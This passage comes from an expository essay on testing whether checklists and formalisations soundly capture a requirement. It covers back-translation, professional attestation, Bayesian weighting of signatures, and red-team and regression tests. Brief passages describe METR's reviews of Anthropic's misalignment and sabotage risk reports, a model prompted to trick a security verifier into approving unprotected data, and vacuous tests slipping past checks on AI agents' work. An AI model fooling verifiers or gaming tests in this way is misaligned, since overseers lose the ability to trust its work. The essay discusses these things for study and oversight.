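Soundness requires only that whatever meets R′ also meets R, so R′ may be stricter than R. Full faithfulness also requires the converse, which matters for completeness. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar one-way test in a system that translates mathematical documents into the proof language Lean. A formal theorem may have a stronger conclusion or weaker assumptions than its source, because proving it still proves the original theorem. For the system to accept such a change, it requires a Lean proof that the altered theorem implies another formal version, closer to the source. Someone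 still has to judge whether that closer version matches the source, because a proof can link a formal statement only to other formal statements, not to ordinary language.

R′ also fixes one reading of the requirement. Given the domain assumptions, a proof about R′ can support the claim that the list is sound on that stated reading. To prove soundness on every admissible reading, the landlord would need a faithful formal version of each.

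### Testing a formal version against its source

One test is back-translation, in which someone who has not seen R puts the formal version back into ordinary language and a second person compares the result with R. A translator who had seen R might fill in a missing condition from memory without noticing. Given only C1 to C3, the translator might write "the letter must mention the balance and a date in easy words", and the manager would see that the requirement to make anything clear was missing.

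Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, automate this for rules about who may use which data. A language model extracts rules from each sentence of a policy, and a fixed template turns every rule back into English. The template has no access to the source sentence, so it can't copy anything from it. A separate language model call then checks whether the source sentence states the rule. On 714 sentences, the full procedure sent 10.5% to human review and found 26 of the 31 that contained errors.

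Back-translation is good at exposing rules that are too broad, such as one that allows access to a patient's whole record when the source allows access only to an identifier. It is less good at exposing omissions, because a missing rule leaves nothing to translate back. In 18 of the 31 errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another. Habib and colleagues therefore added simple checks for words such as "may" or "must" in sentences from which the model extracted no permission or duty.

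A translation has to be compared with the source requirement. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. All 64 final formulas were equivalent to the first ones, but this only compares the formulas with each other. If the first translation wrongly turned "at least 33°C" into "more than 33°C", an accurate back-translation would preserve the mistake, and the formulas would still match. Hall and Eiers also measured how similar the English versions were, with an average of 96.2%, but a similarity score can easily miss a difference of two words.

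Another test compares several independent formalisations. Hall and Eiers had a language model formalise each requirement five times, and a program looked for a situation that one version allowed and another ruled out. For a permitted temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, the versions differed on whether the endpoints were included, and the program returned 33°C and 40°C as the cases to settle. Twelve of the 64 requirements produced conflicting versions. After the model rewrote these 12, its formalisations of them no longer conflicted. This shows that the new wording was more definite, but an engineer still has to confirm that it has the intended meaning.

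If versions disagree, the text is ambiguous or a translator has made a mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every version may follow the same reading of an ambiguous text. Suppose a requirement has two readings and a model picks the more common one 90% of the time. All five versions will follow the common reading in 59% of cases (0.9⁵), and nobody will notice the ambiguity. With 20 versions the figure falls to 12%, but if the model always picks the common reading, more versions won't help. All of Hall and Eiers' versions came from one model, and they warn that models tend to default to the reading most common in their training data.

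People share errors too. Several teams in Escher and colleagues' study separately concluded that a debtor could escape debts from fraud by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right, but thought it was what the statute meant. A vote among such teams would have confirmed the mistake. Translators with different training are less likely to share a misreading, though the same sentence can still mislead them all.

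Another test matches each clause of the source to a part of the formal version, and each part of the formal version to a clause. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code whose programs follow the law section by section and clause by clause. This structure lets a reviewer find clauses that have no code and code that has no basis in any clause. Zhao and colleagues' system does this matching for theorems. If the source assumes that x is above 0 and below 1, and the formal version assumes only that x is above 0, the system reports the second condition as an omission.

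On 300 formal statements, this tracing caught 78% of those that were unfaithful to their source, compared with 64% when the same model judged each statement directly. These figures use corrected labels, because a recheck against a single criterion found that 56 of the 150 statements experts had originally labelled faithful were not. So even in mathematics, people can disagree about faithfulness until someone sets a standard for it.

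Tracing works clause by clause, so it can miss how one clause affects another. In the access-control audit, rules elsewhere in the policy made most of the faithfully transcribed restrictions unsound.

### Whether vagueness makes the claim empty

If "clear" has no settled meaning, a soundness claim about it may seem to have no content either. There may be no fact about whether a borderline letter meets R, and therefore about whether it is a counterexample. The manager could also deflect any criticism of the claim. If a tenant's adviser produces a letter with no breakdown, the manager can reply that "clear" never required one. The manager could even define "clear" as "meets C1, C2 and C3". The claim would then be true of every letter, including the one with two balances, but it would be uninformative.

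This is a good argument against a claim with no stated reading, or with a reading that its author adjusts to fit the checks. It does not work against a claim whose reading the manager wrote down before the list and didn't change. On the ordinary-reader reading, the letter with two balances is a counterexample whatever the manager says afterwards. A stated reading also lets the adviser dispute separately whether a letter meets it and whether it is the right reading for tenants.

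A soundness claim can be refuted even when the requirement is vague. The letter with two balances fails the requirement on all three readings above, so it refutes the claim whichever reading is right. Proving a claim is harder while the reading is unsettled, because every letter that passes the checks must meet the requirement on any reading someone may later defend.

A stated reading is only as definite as its words. "Typical adult" and "could tell" have borderline cases, though fewer than "clear" does. A definite claim can also be about the wrong thing. The federal poverty line is far more exact than "undue hardship", but if a tool uses it as the test, a debtor just above the line who believes the tool may give up on relief that a court would have granted.

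A developer can also leave the doubtful cases out of scope. One team in Escher and colleagues' study refused to code "undue hardship", a phrase that courts read in two ways, and had its tool send student debtors to a lawyer. The team therefore made no claim about what the phrase means. The tool still gave wrong or incomplete advice on how the three types of debt fit together, even though courts agree on how to read that part of the law.

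## What a professional attests

If a landlord can't prove that its checklist is sound, it can ask someone qualified to study the list and sign a statement that it is. The signed statement can be a good reason to believe the soundness claim, depending on what the professional signed and how readily they would have signed for an unsound list. It doesn't make any letter clearer or supply a missing premise.

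### An attestation for the arrears letter

Suppose the manager has turned assumptions A2 and A3 into conditions C4 and C5. A letter now passes only if it presents the ledger balance as the only sum owed and its date as the only deadline. Staff assemble every letter from 40 approved paragraphs and fill in only names, sums and dates. A housing consultant studies this arrangement and signs the following statement.

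| Part | What the consultant writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In my judgement, every letter in scope that meets C1 to C5 makes clear what is owed and by when. |
| Reading of R | "Clear" means that a typical adult who reads English could tell from the letter which sum to pay and by when. |
| Scope | Letters about rent alone, in English, assembled only from the approved paragraphs. |
| Assumptions | The ledger balance is what the tenant owes. I have relied on the rent accounts manager for this and have not checked it. |
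| Grounds | I read all 40 paragraphs and 60 finished letters, and tried to assemble a confusing letter that would pass. I did not interview tenants. |
| Version and date | Checklist version 3, with the paragraphs in use on 2 March 2026. |
| Responsibility | I answer to the landlord, up to £50,000, for any failure to take reasonable care. |

The consultant used much of her skill to narrow the claim. She takes R to concern what a typical English reader could tell from the letter alone, regardless of what language the tenant reads or what other post the tenant has received, so she does not need A4 or A6. She also limits the claim to approved paragraphs. Because she has read every sentence that staff can use, she does not need A5, the doubtful premise that a good reading-age score guarantees a readable letter. That leaves only A1, for which she relies on someone else. The narrower claim is easier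 to defend, but a manager still cannot learn from it whether actual tenants understand their letters.

If staff approve a 41st paragraph in April, the attestation won't cover letters from the landlord that contain it, even though nobody has refuted the attestation. Staff who remember only that "a consultant approved the checklist" are likely to miss this.

The words "in my judgement" also matter, because an honest judgement can be wrong. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a consultant who had read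 none of the paragraphs might sincerely believe that the checklist was sound, but her signature would lead readers to think she had read them.

### Signing for the conclusion, the argument or the procedure

The consultant signed the soundness claim itself. She could instead have signed a statement that the landlord's written argument for soundness is adequate, or that she compared 60 letters with the checklist and all 60 met it. The last statement only reports a procedure, and it can be true even if the checklist is unsound. For example, 60 copies of the letter with two balances would all have met C1, C2 and C3.

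If calling an argument "adequate" means that it is sound in the logician's sense, its conclusion must be true. Reviewers more often mean that there is good evidence for the premises, in which case the conclusion can still be false. A reviewer can also reject an argument but accept its conclusion for other reasons.

METR, the organisation that asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, has done this several times. It reviews parts of the risk reports in which the AI company Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) examined a February report's argument about models that might automate research and development. It found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on this evidence alone. Some of the evidence came from an internal survey on how people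 used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Another review also relied partly on evidence that had accumulated over time. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of sabotage by the same model was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been deployed for weeks without major incidents.

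The best-known example is METR's October review of an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. The argument is about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, and it rests on eight claims. One of these, "Threat modeling is sufficient", appears to serve as the side-claim that Bloomfield and Rushby ask for when an argument goes through a list of hazards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

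Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would learn little about the next model. If the risk is low because a model can't do much, the agreement no longer applies when a more capable model arrives. A convincing argument based on safeguards might have applied to that model too.

Just over two weeks later, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader who treated "below the threshold" and "low risk" as the same finding would have missed this disagreement.

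### What accountants, lawyers and engineers sign

Professions that issue signed attestations have standard wordings for claims of different strength. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international standard for accountants' reports on matters other than past financial accounts. This standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk and says only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. The standard excludes agreed-upon procedures from assurance. In these, an accountant carries out steps the client has chosen.

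For the landlord's letters, the three reports might read:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the letters sent in March met the checklist in all material respects."
- **Limited assurance:** "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the letters sent in March did not meet the checklist."
- **Agreed-upon procedures:** "We compared the balance in 60 letters with the ledger. In 58 the figures matched."

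No practitioner attests in these reports that the checklist is sound. Under the standard, a practitioner evaluates something against criteria, which here are C1 to C5. Before accepting the work, practitioners have to consider whether the criteria are suitable, including whether anything important is missing. An accountant may therefore have made a judgement close to the soundness claim, but the reader sees only a conclusion about the letters, so a landlord who wants the soundness claim signed has to ask for it.

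The standard defines "engagement risk" as the risk of an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, which is the accountant's version of a false pass. The definition doesn't cover the mistake of wrongly criticising accurate information, much as soundness doesn't cover incompleteness.

Lawyers write opinion letters for people about to rely on a contract or a company's legal status. Under the *Statement of Opinion Practices* (2019), which American bar groups drew up, an opinion expresses professional judgement and does not guarantee what a court will do. It covers only the law it names, as that law stands on the date of the letter. The lawyer may rely on facts from other people unless doing so would be unreasonable. American lawyers commonly understand such an opinion as a judgement about how the state's highest court would decide the question, so in the terms used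 earlier it is a claim about the later reading. A lawyer who thinks a court could go either way may set out the arguments on both sides instead of giving a plain answer.

An engineer's certificate is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Under a California statute, a licensed engineer who uses the word "certify" is expressing a professional opinion, not giving a warranty or guarantee. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans in a subject they are not competent in, or plans not prepared under their direction and control. The engineer's signature is valuable because the signer was close enough to the work to know how the design came about. An auditor is supposed to have had no part in the work and so has no reason to defend it, which makes the auditor's signature valuable too, and a landlord could reasonably want both.

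### Cryptographic attestation

Computer-security engineers use "attestation" differently. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a certain secret key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, builds a control system for AI agents out of such signatures. An agent that wants to release new software must first collect signed statements from three separate services: one runs the tests, one records code reviews and one scans for security flaws. A central hub then checks that:

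1. each signature is genuine;
2. each statement was made for this particular request;
3. no statement has expired;
4. none is missing.

The hub applies a fixed policy only after that, such as requiring that all tests passed and at least two reviewers approved. The agent can't forge the evidence because it doesn't hold the services' keys. But as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the hub verifies that a service signed a statement, not that the statement is true. The landlord's rent system could sign "balance £640 at 9 a.m." when nobody had entered last week's payment of £200, and the signature would still be genuine. The design also doesn't ensure that the policy is the right one.

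Signed statements can also be true and still leave out what matters. Fernandez (2026), in *Reconstructive Authority Model*, calls this the difference between integrity and coverage, and proves that correct attestation does not guarantee a valid action. In the proof, a system decides from the attested facts alone, and some unattested fact makes the action wrong. The attested facts are the same whether or not that other fact holds, so the system goes ahead. The proof assumes that an unattested fact can change the right answer, which is already most of the conclusion, but the assumption is usually realistic, as A6 shows for the letters. Fernandez proposes that the system list its assumptions and what it can't observe alongside the proven facts, and halt when these don't justify the action.

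Some cryptography establishes more than origin. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a short proof that its action satisfies a formal condition. Others can check the proof without redoing the work or trusting the agent. The method turns the condition into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only if they are equal. "Both P and Q" becomes the sum of their two values, and "P or Q" becomes the product.

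Take the letter that gives the balance as both £640 and £910 when the ledger says £640. The condition that at least one of the figures matches the ledger becomes:

**(640 − 640)² × (910 − 640)² = 0 × 72,900 = 0, so it is true.**

The condition that both figures match becomes:

**(640 − 640)² + (910 − 640)² = 0 + 72,900 = 72,900, so it is false.**

Even if a certificate proved the first condition beyond reasonable doubt, the tenant would still not know which sum to pay. Gabbay states that a certificate does not prove that the formal specification is the right one.

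### Why a signature is a reason to believe

The philosopher Richard Moran argued in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) that being told something differs from finding evidence of it. A footprint is evidence regardless of what anyone intends. A person who tells you something offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth, and on Moran's view that assurance gives you a reason to believe them. This account fits signatures well. The consultant may have muttered weeks earlier that the checklist looked fine, but by signing she let the landlord hold her to it.

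Critics such as Jennifer Lackey object that an unreliable speaker's assurance gives no good reason to believe anything, however sincerely the speaker accepts responsibility. Another objection concerns eavesdroppers. If a tenants' adviser finds the attestation in the landlord's files, she seems to have as much reason as the manager to think the checklist sound, even though the consultant offered her no assurance. Moran can answer that the manager, unlike the adviser, has a right to complain if the claim is false. English law makes a similar distinction. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, even though the investor and the company had read the same accounts.

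The objections seem right about belief, and Moran seems right about who may hold the signer to account. Someone deciding whether the checklist is sound needs to know whether the consultant would have signed it if it were unsound. Her accepting responsibility matters indirectly, because it may make her more careful.

### How far a signature should move an opinion

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. The odds that a decomposition is sound, after a professional signs, are:

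**odds before × (share of sound decompositions they sign ÷ share of unsound decompositions they sign).**

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a professional signs 90% of the sound decompositions that clients bring and 30% of the unsound ones. The ratio is 3, so a signature raises even odds of soundness to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. Counting gives the same answer. If the professional signs 90 of 100 sound decompositions and 30 of 100 unsound ones, 90 of the 120 signed decompositions are sound.

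The probability that a signed list is sound also depends on how common sound lists are. If only one list in ten is sound, a signature raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, so a signed list is still only 25% likely to be sound. Refusals are evidence too, because this professional refuses 10% of sound lists and 70% of unsound ones. If a list was 50% likely to be sound, a refusal lowers that to 12.5%.

A stricter professional who signs 60% of sound lists and 10% of unsound ones is six times as likely to sign a sound list as an unsound one, so the signature raises a 50% chance that a list is sound to 86%. The stricter professional's signature is stronger evidence, even though they reject many sound lists. Clients may not value it more, since they also pay when the professional refuses to sign.

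These rates are invented, and a real landlord would rarely know them. A professional body could estimate them by mixing lists with known faults into its members' ordinary work, though planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

Without such figures, a layperson needs other evidence. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that someone can use to choose between experts whose reasoning they can't follow: the experts' arguments and replies to each other, agreement by other experts, credentials and assessments by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests, and their track records. All five are indirect evidence about the two signing rates. Arguments are the hardest for a layperson to use, because a fluent speaker can seem to win an exchange while being wrong.

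Goldman also showed that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if they would have agreed with the first expert whatever the first said. Suppose a second consultant has the same signing rates as the first. If the two judge independently, their signatures together have a ratio of 9, which raises even odds to 90%. If the second always copies the first, the figure stays at 75%. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, it is about 81%.

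One precaution is to have reviewers write down a verdict before they see anyone else's. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) include such a step in a procedure for accountants who work with language models. They haven't tested whether it improves judgement, and they warn that an accountant may cling to a mistaken first estimate.

A signature is also weaker evidence if the manager can choose among professionals. Suppose the manager asks three independent consultants, each of whom signs 90% of sound lists and 30% of unsound ones, and shows the landlord only a signature. The manager will get at least one signature for 99.9% of sound lists and 65.7% of unsound ones (1 − 0.7³). A signature is then only about 1.5 times as likely for a sound list as for an unsound one, so it raises a 50% probability that the list is sound to only about 60%. The landlord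 should therefore ask how many consultants refused to sign.

### Competence and feedback

Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by going outside on the day, even if they can't follow the calculations. Soundness claims seldom get such a test, because when a tenant misunderstands a letter and, as usually happens, pays late or pays the wrong sum, the consultant isn't told.

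This affects the consultant's competence as well as the landlord's ability to judge it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only in environments that are regular enough to learn and that give them feedback to learn from. A consultant who never hears about confused tenants may become more confident over 20 years without getting better. The landlord could fix part of this by phoning a few tenants each month, asking what they think they owe and by when, and passing their answers on to the consultant.

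The problem is severe in safety engineering because serious accidents are rare. In "Forecasts or fortune-telling" (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander reviewed research from several disciplines on expert judgements of safety risk. Analysts feel more confident when they consult experts, ask several of them and combine the answers by a structured method. Rae and Alexander asked whether these steps improve accuracy as much as confidence. They doubted that experts' skills include estimating how likely a particular future event is.

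Their doubts apply more to a consultant's signed judgement that no confusing letter would pass the checks than to her search for one. She can find such a letter without estimating a probability, and anyone can verify her example.

Huang and colleagues usefully distinguish the organisational rule that a responsible person must sign from the empirical question of whether that person's involvement makes the result more accurate. An organisation may have good reasons to require a signature even if accuracy doesn't improve, for example so that someone has to deal with complaints.

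### Independence and the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

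Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" when it presented its work as finished, and had not told its customer how many. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became largely a paperwork exercise.

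Someone who signs without reading will sign sound and unsound safety cases at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the signature is no evidence that a case is sound. QinetiQ's formal independence did not help, because independence only removes a reason to sign a bad safety case, and the signer still has to find out whether the case is bad. We can't infer from one disaster how often people sign without reading, because nobody investigates the paperwork of aircraft that land safely.

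METR's reviews raise the opposite worry, that reviewers who do read the documents may be too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

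The terms of the reviews give this some support. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

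Yet that review was openly critical, and Anthropic redacted nothing. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would have been less likely to write it, so the criticism is some evidence of independence. Disagreement with the conclusion that "the risk is low" would have been stronger evidence, because that is the conclusion a company most needs.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that people have to take less on trust. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but could form their own view of what the evidence means. They could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which is difficult when they see only a verdict. This would give laypeople more of what Goldman thought they needed.

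Confidentiality limits how much a professional's attestation can show. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The evaluators kept the right to disclose the redactions. Readers are better off knowing that much of the conclusion relies on METR's judgement, but they still can't check that judgement.

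### Whether liability makes a claim likelier to be true

Liability can make a signed claim more likely to be true, because a signer who must pay for mistakes has a reason to avoid them. Suppose a consultant earns £500 for signing and would lose £10,000 if the checklist proved unsound. If she cares only about money, she signs when she thinks the chance of unsoundness is below 5% (£500 ÷ £10,000). If the loss rises to £50,000, she signs only below 1%. She may also spend longer looking for faults, which the landlord can fix before she signs.

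Liability makes a professional's signature more informative only if she can tell good lists from bad ones. If she can't, a larger penalty makes her refuse to sign both kinds more often, in equal proportion. She then signs fewer lists, but the likelihood ratio stays at 1, so her signature is no more informative.

Professionals can also respond by promising less. The consultant's attestation assumes the ledger is accurate, so she isn't answerable for a payment that nobody entered. This makes her claim more likely to be true, but the landlord keeps the risk she has excluded. Two attestations with the same headline can rest on very different assumptions, so comparing them requires reading those assumptions.

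The law usually weakens the incentive further. Professionals are generally liable only for negligence, so a consultant who took reasonable care and was still wrong owes nothing. This rewards care that she can document, and documented care can turn into a procedure followed for its own sake. Insurance also spreads the cost of any claim across everyone who pays premiums. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging careless consultants more, but only if they can tell who is careless.

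Compensation shifts the cost of an error but doesn't correct it. The consultant in the example is liable only to the landlord. If a confusing letter leads a tenant to pay too little and the landlord sues her for the rest, the landlord may recover its losses from the consultant, but the tenant has no claim under the attestation.

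## What red-team and regression tests show

Before she signed, the housing consultant tried and failed to assemble a confusing letter that would pass the checklist. Suppose two officers later spend a day on the same task with the same 40 approved paragraphs, and one produces this: "You owe £640 in rent. Please pay it by 30 April. We will collect the rent you owe by direct debit." The letter gives the ledger balance as the only sum owed and 30 April as the only deadline, so it meets C1 to C5. But the tenant can't tell whether to pay the £640 or wait for the landlord to take it.

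The officers have carried out a red-team test, a deliberate search for counterexamples. If the landlord stores their letter and reruns the checklist on it after every change, the letter becomes a regression test. Managers may call either "testing the checklist", but a clean red-team test means that a search for new faults found none, whereas a clean regression test means only that old faults have not come back.

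### How each test works

For the arrears letter, a red-team test could go like this:

1. The landlord writes down the version of the checklist, its scope and the reading of R. Here the consultant's attestation supplies all three.
2. The officers write letters that they expect to pass the checks and confuse a reader.
3. They run the checks and set aside any letter that fails, because the checklist would have stopped it.
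4. Someone who did not write the letter decides whether it meets R. The landlord might ask ten adults from outside the office what they would pay and when, having fixed beforehand how many wrong answers make a letter unclear.
5. If the letter is unclear, the landlord confirms that it is in scope and examines each condition by hand. If all of them hold, it is a counterexample. If not, a check needs fixing.
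6. The landlord stores the letter, the verdict, the name of whoever gave it, the reason and the version of the checklist.

The officers should also record what they tried without success, so that later readers can tell whether "no counterexamples found" came after a week of work or ten minutes.

A regression test needs no new judgement about clarity. The landlord keeps a set of letters with their correct verdicts, including clear letters that must pass and unclear ones that must fail. After each change to the conditions, scripts or approved paragraphs, a program runs the checks on the whole set, and staff investigate any verdict that differs from the stored one. If a stored verdict is wrong, the test will treat that wrong result as correct every time.

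In *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, Castle and Rubeck (2026) assign these decisions to different people. Their method is for AI coding agents that repair software whose rules nobody has fully written down. A subject expert says whether an output is right, and an authorised operator decides whether the correction becomes policy. The test program only runs the cases. The method also keeps an archive of every accepted counterexample and the rule that changed because of it, along with a smaller regression set that the program runs routinely. A landlord with fifty letters that each contain two balances could routinely run one or two of them and still have a record of why the rule exists.

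### What a passed regression suite proves

Castle and Rubeck prove a theorem about their regression set. If the software passes the test program, its output satisfies the coded checks on every case in the set. The proof is short, because the program runs every case and demands exactly that. For the landlord's checklist, with T as the set of stored letters, the equivalent is:

**for every x in T, the checklist gives the stored answer for x.**

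The soundness claim is about every x in scope. Castle and Rubeck state that their theorem does not cover cases outside the set or properties that the checks leave out.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) show in *SWE-PROOF* how much a fixed set of tests can miss. They wrote formal specifications for the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose patches METR had asked maintainers to review, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write patches. Around a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test violated the specification on at least one input. Some of these specifications may be stricter than the maintainers would be, although Ma and colleagues had tried to refute each one before using it.

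### Detection power

A red team can find faults that no stored case covers, but it can also miss them. Its detection power is the probability that it would find a counterexample if the decomposition were unsound. This probability limits how strongly a search that finds nothing supports soundness. If the search would have found nothing even in an unsound decomposition, its result is no evidence of soundness.

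For random sampling, one can calculate the power. Suppose a fault makes a share p of letters unclear, a reader recognises an unclear letter with probability s, and the reader examines n letters drawn independently. Then:

**detection power = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.**

The consultant read 60 finished letters. If they were a random sample and the direct-debit paragraph spoiled 1% of all letters, she had a 45% chance of reading at least one spoiled letter. If she would have noticed the problem in only half of the spoiled letters she read, her chance of finding it was 26%. She had also read all 40 paragraphs, but reading them one at a time could not reveal a conflict between any of the 780 possible pairs.

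A large set of tests can still have almost no chance of catching a particular fault. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) presents a checker for automatic edits to programs in Scratch, a language used mainly by children. The checker should accept an edit only if players will notice no difference. It handles six families of edits, such as removing unused images or deleting code that never runs. Each family had its own tests, 274 in all, and the checker passed every one.

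An independent audit of the combined checker then found eight edits that it wrongly accepted. One edit removed an unused costume (an image that a character can wear), which renumbered the costumes after it. A second character displayed the number of the first character's current costume, so players saw a different number although the picture stayed the same. The tests for removing images had never included another character reading that number, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught the error.

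Si and Zhang fixed all eight faults, stored a regression test for each, and tried 4,278 deliberately altered edits, none of which the checker accepted. But they had made each one by adding a second, undeclared change to a proposed edit, so a checker that still had the costume fault could reject all 4,278 just by detecting the extra change. They tested the other safeguards separately by running programs before and after each accepted edit. To confirm that the safeguards stop harmful edits, they also ran an editing program that ignored them. It made 79 deletions, of which 18 visibly changed a program's behaviour, and the checker rejected all 18.

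Repeated attacks give another indication of power. In *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a language model points to code that supposedly stops web users from reaching other people's data, and a separate verifier decides whether it does. Yang and colleagues told a model to get the verifier to approve unprotected data. The first attempt succeeded for three of 34 known flaws. They added a rule for each hole and continued the attacks. Three of 27 later attempts found another hole, the last of them in the version that the researchers had declared final.

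They fixed that hole too, and warn that further attempts may find more. If each attempt has a one-in-nine chance of finding a hole, as these figures suggest, ten attempts in a row will find nothing 31% of the time (8/9 to the tenth power). A developer who stopped after ten attempts that found nothing would have little reason to call the verifier finished.

### Planted faults

One way to estimate a red team's power is to have somebody else plant faults for it to find. A colleague could weaken the landlord's checklist in 20 different ways, for instance by dropping the ban on second balances, and give the officers an hour with each version. If they find a counterexample to 16 of the 20, their estimated power is 80%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. The estimate applies only to hour-long searches for faults like the planted ones.

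Programmers do the same by making small changes to correct code and counting how many their tests catch. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports such a trial on software that AI agents had written to check other programs' proofs. One part, a parser that reads input files, had no second implementation to compare with. Of 18 faults planted in it, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false results. With 101 more tests, the suite caught all 18, but that is not a fair estimate of how well it would catch other faults, because the 18 were known by then.

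Philipp also planted defects to test the rules for accepting the agents' work. Seven of the defects were vacuous tests, such as an empty test, a skipped test and a comparison of a file with itself. The system accepted all seven because nobody had built a check for them. Philipp notes that planting defects tests a system only against attacks that someone can name.

That limit is one reason planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Another is that earlier reviewers have already removed the obvious real faults, but not the obvious planted ones. Planted faults also tend to be single small changes, while a real fault may arise only when two paragraphs, each harmless alone, appear in the same letter. Officers may also search harder when they know a fault is there.

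The difference matters most when someone uses planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain, as Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972. Suppose the officers find 16 of 20 planted faults and four real ones. If they were as likely to find a real fault as a planted one, there were about five real faults (4 ÷ 0.8), so about one remains. If they were half as likely, there were about ten (4 ÷ 0.4), so about six remain.

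Evidence is mixed on how well planted faults stand in for real ones. René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs in 2014. For 73% of them, but not the other 27%, tests that exposed the real fault also caught standard planted faults that the other tests had missed.

Planted faults can also be hard to find. Yang and colleagues made 33 by subtly weakening real security fixes. They compared several tools on the 31 for which every tool gave an answer, and on 41 real flaws. The coding agent Codex CLI raised an alarm on 30 of the 31 planted flaws and 40 of the real ones. A language model given only the relevant code flagged a smaller share of the planted flaws (14 of 31) than of the real ones (26 of 41). But counting alarms overstates what the tools found, since Codex CLI pointed to the right place in only 23 of the 41 real cases. For the same reason, the landlord should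 count a planted fault as found only if the officers can produce a letter that exploits it.

### Letting programs look for counterexamples

Programs can do much of a red team's work. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) turns a written policy into narrow questions for a small language model, joined by ordinary code. The resulting program is a decomposition in the sense used here. A stronger model then plays two adversaries. One reads the whole program and writes cases it expects the program to get wrong. The other takes one question at a time and looks for cases where the question no longer matches its clause of the policy.

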